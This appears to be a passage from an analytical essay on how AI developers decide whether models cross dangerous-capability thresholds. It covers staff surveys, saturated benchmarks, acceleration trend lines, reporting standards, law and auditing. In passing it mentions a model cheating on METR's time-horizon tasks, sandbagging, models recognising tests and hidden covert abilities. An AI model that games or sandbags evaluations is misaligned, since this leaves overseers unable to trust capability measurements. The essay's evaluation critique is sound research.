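If half of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model could do the job, four picked at random would still all have said no 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The bound for a run of failures allows a share of up to 53%, so even a unanimous no didn't quite show that the true share was under half. The four also weren't a random sample. They had the same employer and similar ways of working, so they could all have missed a strength that showed only in other kinds of work.

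Anthropic could accept a weak survey at that point because Opus 4 also scored below the cutoff on most tests of AI research. Six months later, it could no longer rely on such scores.

### Claude Opus 4.5 reaches the cutoffs

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed the cutoffs on most tasks in the company's main set of AI-research tests, which were by then saturated or close to it.

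| Test | Cutoff | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model faster | 4 times | 2.99 times | 16.53 times |
| Building tools to help a weaker model (best run) | 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.975 |
| Writing a compiler (basic tests) | 90% | 64% | 93.7% |
| Software problems of more than an hour | over 50% | 39.5% | 47% |

On a second set of research tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 against a cutoff of 0.6. It stayed below the cutoff for the software problems, but solving two more of the 45 would have put it over. It passed only 69% of the compiler's harder tests, which left room for a higher score.

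After scores like these, a developer can no longer use the tests to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, but the scores don't show that it has. The threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Most of the test tasks would take an expert a day or less, whereas a junior researcher has to keep a project going for weeks and work with other people. Anthropic believed Opus 4.5 would fail at that, but had no scored test to show it.

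The company said it might build longer tasks. It also suspected that a representative set of tasks could cost more, and work less well, than measuring how much AI speeds up the company's research. That is right in principle, because no sample of tasks resembles the research as closely as the research itself, but the speed-up is hard to measure.

Anthropic also made the judgment matter less. For a model above this threshold, its policy required security that Opus 4.5 already had and a written argument that the model was unlikely to do serious harm while pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic promised to write such an argument for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. The company could then leave close cases undecided without breaking the policy. This works only while it can already provide the safeguards required at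 the next level.

### Staff surveys become the main evidence

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 technical staff, most of them among the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. None thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two described it as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats.

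The rule-out also required the median estimate of the productivity boost to be below 3 times. The median was 2 times (a 100% improvement) and the mean was 3.2 times (220%), so the requirement would not have been met if Anthropic had used the mean. A median limits the effect of a few wild guesses, but the few people with very high estimates may have found a better way to use the model, and a threshold about what a model *can* do depends on the best way anyone has found.

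Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but thought the survey's rule was too lax. He argued that if even a quarter of the staff believed the model could replace a junior researcher, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could. Anthropic's rule would have allowed eight of the 18 respondents to say yes.

Suppose, for illustration, that each respondent would say yes 30% of the time if the model had the ability and 5% of the time if it didn't. The first figure is low because many people never find the best way to use a model. If the respondents judge independently, four yes answers out of 16 are about 33 times as likely when the model has the ability as when it doesn't.

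In the next survey, five of 16 respondents gave a worrying answer at first. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated and the survey was its main evidence. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February report, Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The five chose something other than the lowest answer on offer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

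Anthropic then contacted those five. It concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.

The table shows what each survey could establish if the respondents had been a random sample of staff.

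| Survey | Answers that the model was below the threshold | Highest share of staff who might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 4 of 4 | 53% |
| Opus 4.5 | 18 of 18 | 15% |
| Opus 4.6, first answers | 11 of 16 | 55% |
| Opus 4.6, after the follow-up | 15 of 15 | 18% |

The first answers for Opus 4.6 were not enough to show that under half of the staff disagreed, but the answers after the follow-up were. Asking people what they meant is reasonable, but Anthropic asked only those whose answers implied a higher risk, so the follow-up could correct false alarms but not misses. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question too. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it received only summaries of the conversations.

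Colleagues also influence each other, so the limits in the table are too low. If the correlation between their opinions were 0.3 (an invented figure), the design effect would make 18 respondents equivalent to about three independent ones.

The lowest option is also too broad, because sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%. In the earlier example, ruling out the threshold required a probability below 5%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write any percentage. It also wanted more neutral wording, because respondents were told that Anthropic would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out, and were asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

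METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. It based that conclusion largely on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science.

Later figures give a reason to distrust staff estimates in general. In October 2026, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that over the preceding year the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same factor. But METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort, according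 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Inflated productivity estimates lead to false alarms. Answers to the question about replacing a junior researcher may instead underestimate the model, because someone who has used it for two hours can't know what it would do with better tools and several weeks. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

### Expert opinion and comparison with earlier models

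To assess weapons risks, Anthropic already relied on expert opinion alongside its uplift trials. A specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned Opus 4.5 for two days and wrote a report. Anthropic had set no cutoff for this assessment. Unlike earlier models, Opus 4.5 produced some creative ideas that the specialist found credible. Anthropic called this a preliminary early warning sign and planned more tests. A specialist can notice a new kind of ability that no fixed test would have covered, but Anthropic can't estimate from one person's report how much another specialist would have disagreed.

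Comparing a new model with an earlier one takes less work. In May 2026, Anthropic supported its conclusions about Claude Opus 4.8 by noting that the model was no more capable than the company's most capable existing model. If the stronger model is below a threshold, the weaker one should be too.

The argument fails if the first judgment was wrong, or if the new model is better at the specific capability that creates the risk. Small differences also accumulate when each model becomes the reference for the next. If a developer calls models "comparable" when they are within 5% of each other, models can improve by 63% over ten steps while each is still called comparable to the one before.

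### Four judgments in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, from April, was a clear advance over earlier models, so comparing it with them couldn't settle whether it had crossed a risk threshold. For automated research, Anthropic's evidence included an outside test in which the model worked on an unpublished machine-learning problem. It tested hypotheses and debugged failures competently but did not reach the final insight. The testers had too little time to get the most out of the model, so the result is only a lower bound on its ability. For novel weapons, Anthropic had the virology uplift trial, in which people using the model fell short of the revised cutoff.

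In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers at AI research and that its abilities were "on the expected trendline of improvement". Anthropic added that this was consistent with outside tests by METR, which had found that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

Anthropic was much less sure about CB-2, its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The model's results in the small expert trials were near the border, and Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The threshold at the time covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors with novel weapons. Anthropic's judgment therefore depended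 on a narrow distinction between helping such actors and helping them make something new.

In July, Anthropic returned to comparing models when it assessed Claude Opus 5. The model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, and about as good as Mythos 5 at AI research. Anthropic concluded that it was not close to substituting for the company's research staff and had crossed neither threshold. On novel weapons, Anthropic had little certainty about Mythos 5, so a comparison with that model can't give much certainty about Opus 5.

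By September, the question for automated research was how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The threshold is a doubling, which this figure alone could not rule out.

METR also evaluated Opus 5.5, in partnership with Anthropic. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the evaluation under 22 September. METR reportedly used five tasks and had ten business days. A model that failed all five tasks could still have a success rate of up to 45% on tasks of that kind, and ten days leave little time to study failures and improve the model's tools. METR also reportedly stated expressly that it had not verified compliance with a threshold, which matters because readers could easily mistake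 an outside evaluation for confirmation of Anthropic's determination.

### How a trend line becomes evidence

Anthropic's trend line uses the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. When some benchmarks saturate, harder ones keep the score informative. To estimate acceleration, an analyst divides the best models' gain in points per year over a later period by their gain per year over an earlier one.

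The result is sensitive to both rates. In an invented example, models gained 10 points a year until the latest year, when they gained 19, a ratio of 1.9. If the newest model's score is 2 points too high, the true gain is 17 points and the ratio is 1.7. If instead the earlier rate was unusually slow and 12 points would be a fairer baseline, the ratio is 1.6.

Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 gave a ratio of 1.7, while METR calculated 1.9 in November because it included models that Anthropic had not released. METR's 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. If all ratios are treated as equally likely beforehand on a logarithmic scale, the probability that the true ratio exceeds 2 is roughly 40%, so the estimate neither established nor ruled out the doubling. METR also warned that the index measures easily checked tasks and may overstate real progress, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may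 have been unusually slow.

A new technique can accelerate AI progress without any automation of research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At Anthropic, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and estimated that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI. On the 1.9 figure, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

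Other data can suggest a higher number. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagreed. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, an eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in work done. Doubling researchers' output also need not double the pace of progress, which depends on computing power as well.

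A change in trend is detected late, because several models have to appear before a new slope is visible. In June, Anthropic considered Mythos 5 to be on trend. METR later estimated that growth had been nearly twice as fast since October 2025, so part of the acceleration may already have been under way by then. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold had already been crossed after she read METR's report. Anthropic made its own determination five days after the report, based on expected future models.

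### Two rewritten thresholds

Anthropic reworded two of its risk thresholds during the year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites the company's August 2026 Risk Report. CB-2 used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors with novel weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to the article, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but judged that they did not meet the new threshold.

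Under the old wording, that acknowledgement would have made it very hard to defend ruling out CB-2. The new wording sets a higher threshold. Anthropic can reasonably argue that the old threshold was vague, and that a model which speeds up a team of experts is less dangerous than one that removes the need for them. But the statement "CB-2 not crossed" means different things in June and August.

The new wording is clearer but harder to test. A developer can measure significant help by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Measuring substitution requires comparing teams that have the model with teams that have a world-class specialist, and such specialists are scarce by definition. If team scores have a standard deviation of 13 points and the specialist teams are 10 points better on average, the developer would need about 21 teams of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting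 the difference in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Anthropic's plant-biology exercise for Mythos 5 had three of each, and its specialists were not necessarily world-class.

The threshold for automated research has also moved from one entry-level researcher, the subject of the staff surveys, to the entire research staff or a doubling of the pace of progress. The doubling condition addresses one of METR's objections to the February report, that ruling out full automation was not enough because AI could greatly accelerate progress while people still chose the research direction. A developer can estimate the pace without writing new tasks, but it has to choose a baseline and identify what caused any speedup. In August, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, while METR found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

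### Do many weak signals add up?

When the only direct measurement is poor, it would be a mistake to ignore other evidence. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. After it discarded the attempts in which the model had cheated, its estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider this measurement robust. It used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement. That judgment has held up so far, since OpenAI later rated even the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra only High in that area.

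Several independent signals can give much stronger evidence than one. Suppose a harmless model has a 90% chance of a reassuring result on each of five such checks, and a dangerous model has a 30% chance. One reassuring result is three times as likely from the harmless model. Five are 243 times as likely, because the ratios multiply. Five reassuring results would reduce an initial 50% probability that the model is dangerous to 0.4%.

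A small chance of a shared error removes most of this gain. If there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model would look harmless on all five checks for the same reason, the five results are only about six times as likely if the model is harmless as if it is dangerous. The probability that the model is dangerous then falls only to about 15%, instead of 0.4%, and further checks with the same weakness can't lower it. Sandbagging or poor prompting limits what a run of failures can show in the same way, but here the limit applies to a whole collection of different-looking evidence.

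Anthropic's signals share some weaknesses. Its staff answer the surveys, run the comparisons and maintain the index, mostly using the same models and tools. If they have all overlooked a better way to use a model, every signal will understate its abilities. Comparisons and trend lines also assume that abilities improve smoothly. Greenblatt said that his agreement about Opus 4.5 depended heavily on that assumption. In February 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process was "breaking down", although he considered the release of Opus 4.6 correct.

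Adding a signal with a different weakness helps more than adding another of the same kind. METR's review of Opus 4.6 did this by considering months of public use alongside the staff survey, since outside users don't share the habits of Anthropic's researchers. Its November investigation combined the index with records of computing power and about 15 interviews. The computing records could not show how much AI had helped, but they ruled out a rival explanation that the index and interviews could not.

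Although these sources agreed, METR's overall range was wider than the one from the index alone. The index gave an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but METR would not be surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3 or 3 times. A wider range is right when the sources may share an error, even though it makes it impossible to tell from the evidence so far whether the acceleration has reached a threshold of exactly 2.

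## Can outsiders check these judgments from what is published?

METR based its estimate on records and interviews that Anthropic gave it. Most outsiders have to work from what a developer publishes, mainly the *system card* (or model card), a report on a model's abilities and safety tests. To repeat the step from scores to a determination, a reader needs to know:

- how many tasks or participants the test had, and how the developer chose them
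- how many runs the model made at each task
- whether the score is an average, a best attempt or something else, and how refusals count
- what the error bars mean, and whether they cover chance in the tasks, the runs or both
- the cutoff, and whether the developer set it before seeing the results
- how well people did on the same test, and how many of them took it
- which results would have led to the opposite decision

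One missing detail in a report can hide a real difference between models. OpenAI reported that its models o3 and o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which SecureBio asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that OpenAI used an easier format, with one correct choice per question. When SecureBio later required the models to pick out every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier format may have reached a ceiling. OpenAI stated which format it used but not how that choice could affect the result, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended format.

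Even the newer scores are hard to interpret without the number of questions. With 100 questions, chance alone would produce a gap of at least nine points about 19% of the time. With 400, it would do so about 1% of the time. (This treats the two scores as independent. Both models answered the same questions, so a reader with the question-by-question results could make a sharper comparison.)

### Three system cards against the list

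Reed and colleagues compared the system cards of three models from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They chose these cards for being among the most detailed available. The table shows the items on which the three cards can be compared directly.

| What a reader needs | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled confidence interval on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
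| Human score on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cutoffs for individual tests | No | For most tests | No |
| Full account of the prompts and tools used | No | No | No |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

The numbers of tasks and runs don't fit into such a table because they vary between tests in the same card. Anthropic gives both numbers for the 42 software problems it used to test Opus 4, but doesn't give the number of runs for the robot training or DNA screening tests. OpenAI's later card for GPT-6 Astra gives both numbers for ExploitBench.

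The developers could improve their reporting a lot by copying each other. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were at least partly met by at least one card, but no single test came close to meeting that many. The best-reported test for Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. One o3 test met 11 of 20, and another met 8 of 22.

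The missing human scores matter a great deal for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google DeepMind compared only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Their comparison is flawed on the virology test, where the experts took a harder format than the model did. But the other five tests still put the model at or above expert level, which readers could not have learned from the original model card.

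Poor reporting is common outside safety testing too. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 100,000 published results on general benchmarks and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature. Where developers and outsiders had both reported a result, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and developers supplied none.

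In one study, only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% limit about half the time. A developer's unconfirmed score may therefore be off by more than its error bars, which cover chance but not differences in how people run the test.

### Strong scores, reassuring conclusions

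In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that the companies' results often looked strong but were presented as reassuring without explanation. OpenAI judged o3 to be just below its High threshold in biology. According to Stein-Perlman, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and OpenAI thought the fourth was nearly saturated.

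Such scores can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, so OpenAI needed other evidence. It cited none, and three months later it treated ChatGPT agent as High.

Stein-Perlman also doubted that developers' tests showed their models' full abilities. METR scored the updated Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 0.51 on a set of research tasks for which Anthropic reported 0.21. Anthropic noted that the scores weren't directly comparable, but didn't explain the difference. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its one test of AI research, and later about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow the model several attempts. Readers can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's ability or the way it was tested unless they know the prompts, tools and number of attempts.

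Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight companies for Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, and asked whether the biology tests supported Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 ASL-3 protections. Anthropic described ten biology tests for Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and a smaller related model. Ho and Berg found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any.

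Models had saturated most of the public question sets. The main exception was the virology test, on which expert virologists average 22.1% in their own specialities. Ho and Berg thought this test was the most informative of the common ones, but were wary of inferring real-world help from any set of questions. They also couldn't find out where Anthropic's uplift cutoffs came from, and questioned whether anyone could have reached the upper one.

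Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Written tests provide little evidence of physical laboratory skills or access to equipment, which many sceptics consider the real obstacles. But the evidence made the danger plausible enough that Anthropic could not rule it out, so they judged the ASL-3 decision "largely justified".

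This is compatible with Stein-Perlman's criticism. A developer can make a precautionary designation when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, and weak tests are enough for that. Clearing o3 or Claude Sonnet 4 required ruling this out, which the same weak tests could not do.

Critics can be much more precise when a developer publishes its numbers. Greenblatt could call Anthropic's staff-survey rule too lax because the company had published it, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi could show that some negative results were underpowered because the number of attempts was public. A developer that publishes little avoids such criticism, so the amount of criticism a company receives is a poor guide to the quality of its tests.

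### Secrecy, overall judgment and whether it matters

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A complete grading rubric for a weapons plan could help someone write a better plan, and published questions can end up in a model's training data. Prompting methods may also be commercially valuable. But other details, such as the size of a control group, wouldn't help an attacker. Ho and Berg thought the need for secrecy explained only part of the problem, since companies also omitted harmless facts such as the range of possible scores.

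*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the developer show dangerous details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the card. A developer can also publish a single question with the sensitive parts blacked out. Reed and colleagues found no example questions in any of the three cards, although OpenAI had published redacted ones in earlier work.

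Developers can also reply that they weigh all the evidence together, so no single score would have changed their decision. Reed and colleagues accept that this can be the right approach while the science is at an early stage. They still want developers to register in advance which results would suggest a substantially higher risk than expected. This list would not bind developers, who could revise their interpretation as they learned more. With such a list for Opus 4, readers might have known beforehand that an uplift of 2.53 would be too close to a cutoff of 2.8.

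Stein-Perlman wasn't sure how much this matters, because he didn't expect test results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or releases. The record since then is mixed. Anthropic had planned stronger protections for its next most advanced model before it had all of Opus 4's results. But OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, its most advanced model, in August 2026 after only a few days of tests and expert assessments, so it's worth knowing how reliable such results are.

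### Complaints that later reports have met

Anthropic registered two warning signs before Claude Opus 4.5's virology trial, which answers the complaint about when cutoffs were set. It has also begun to lay out its reasoning. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment (models pursuing harmful aims of their own) on eight numbered claims and lists ways the case could fail, for example if models have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes. Critics can now challenge a particular claim instead of guessing which evidence the company relied on.

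In September, Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for Claude Opus 5.5 partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Claude Mythos 5.1. Readers can infer that a model without those weaknesses might be judged differently, but not how much a model would have to improve.

OpenAI explained which new evidence led it from suspecting to concluding that Astra was Critical. For GPT-6.2, it disclosed that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened during development and that it had adjusted the models' refusals in response. Mowshowitz welcomed the plain reporting. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, which gives readers a reason to be careful with the newer model's low scores.

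Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial partly answered the objection about hands-on skills, though only for models from mid-2025.

The result that would have changed the decision is still the item most often missing from what is published. In a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The corresponding estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but asked what higher number would have counted. Readers can see that the estimate rose by almost 80%, but not whether an estimate of 20 or 200 days would have changed the decision.

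Mowshowitz could argue in more detail against Anthropic's judgment on automated research because METR had just published its estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration. The estimate was for a stronger internal model, but he thought Mythos 5.2 was close enough to it in ability that Anthropic could not confidently place Mythos 5.2 below the threshold. Others can dispute how close the two models are, but they know which figures and models the disagreement is about.

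### Standards that developers may follow

STREAM has 28 criteria, and 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society commented on drafts. A model card must state the number of tasks and, if the developer used only part of a test, how it chose that part. For partial credit on uncertainty, the card must give a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty, and for full credit it must also give the number of runs. For full credit on cutoffs, it must state whether the developer set them before or after the test.

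The standard is voluntary and sets no minimum number of tasks or runs. McCaslin and colleagues wanted it to measure only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can still get full marks if the card describes it well. Apart from some preliminary guidance, version 1 also leaves out uplift trials, so it doesn't cover some of Anthropic's most borderline judgments.

STREAM's sample answer shows why a labelled interval may not be enough. In it, an invented model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The variation between runs alone gives almost the same interval, from 42.2% to 52.4% (47.3 ± 1.96 × 8.2/√10). The sample interval therefore seems to cover only chance between runs, and not the choice of questions. A developer could meet the criterion in full and still leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions,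 which is often larger. The standard should also have developers state whether the interval describes success on these exact tasks or on all tasks of the kind.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked on this distinction. NIST's *New Report* introduces a publication called AI 800-3 and warns that common analyses can confuse different notions of performance or misstate uncertainty. The publication recommends *generalised linear mixed models*, which in their simplest form look like this:

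log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *d*

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task, *a* is the model's ability, and *d* is how easy the task is. The analyst assumes the values of *d* follow a bell curve and estimates their spread from all the results together. If the spread is large, adding new tasks will improve precision more than repeating runs, as in Miller's formula.

NIST tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that it quantified uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression. The method would probably help less on a test with ten tasks, because ten values of *d* give little evidence about their spread or whether they follow a bell curve. Pooling results from several models can improve the estimates of difficulty, but it doesn't add tasks.

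NIST's more general guide, AI 800-2, covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmark tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments on a first draft by 31 March 2026. The practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains. Neither publication requires developers to use a certain sample size, repeat their runs or report uncertainty.

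The guidance also tends to leave out the step that matters most for risk thresholds, which is interpreting the results. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, excludes interpretation from its scope, so it gives evaluators no guidance on whether a score of 17 out of 33 is reassuring. It also excludes tests of AI agents, though many of its practices apply to them.

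### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's voluntary Code of Practice and giving the EU AI Office a safety policy that meets the Code's criteria. The Code calls for scientifically rigorous evaluations but sets no minimum number of tasks or runs, so the AI Office has to judge what is rigorous enough. Developers submit their policies to the office rather than to the public, so the office may be able to check more than other outsiders can.

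California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable models to publish their safety policies, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own policy. The law doesn't require a particular method for assessing risk, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026). Companies therefore decide for themselves how large a sample to use and whether to repeat runs or include error bars.

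Holding companies to their own policies may discourage them from writing precise ones. If a developer promises to apply stronger safeguards whenever the upper end of a 95% interval exceeds 2.8, anyone with the data can check whether it kept the promise. A violation is much harder to prove if the developer promises to act when a model provides "significant" help. Stelling and colleagues also note that it's legally unclear what counts as a violation. A minimum standard for reporting would reduce the incentive to write vague policies, because a company could no longer use them to escape scrutiny.

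There is some disagreement over how well California can check compliance with SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as giving government bodies the power to verify companies' claims, but also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The practical difference between the two views is therefore smaller than it first appears, because a power to verify is of little use without people who can examine the tests.

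Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. To the extent that Illinois's SB 315 follows the Californian approach, it holds developers accountable for their published policies but lets them decide how to handle the statistics.

Legislators have set more exact rules for reporting accidents than for reporting test results. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A rule for tests could be just as simple, requiring only the number of tasks, the number of runs and an uncertainty interval beside each score.

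### What an auditor could add

Some items will never be public, so readers need someone they trust to examine them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for independent auditors who review confidential information and publish their conclusions, as auditors do in other industries. It proposes four levels of assurance and argues that current outside assessments use too little non-public information.

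An auditor could see the result of every run, including those the developer discarded, and check when the developer set its cutoff. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest to this so far. But METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with surveyed staff, so it could not fully check whether the company had influenced their answers.

Few companies have committed to much checking, even internally. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. California's legislature passed a bill that would have required audits, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it.

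An audit also needs enough time and access to answer its question. Checking the number of participants and the date of a cutoff may take a day, but finding out whether better prompts or tools would have raised a model's score requires rerunning the tests. METR reportedly had only ten business days to evaluate Opus 5.5. Auditors should therefore specify which of the developer's results they confirmed, which they reproduced and which they took on trust.
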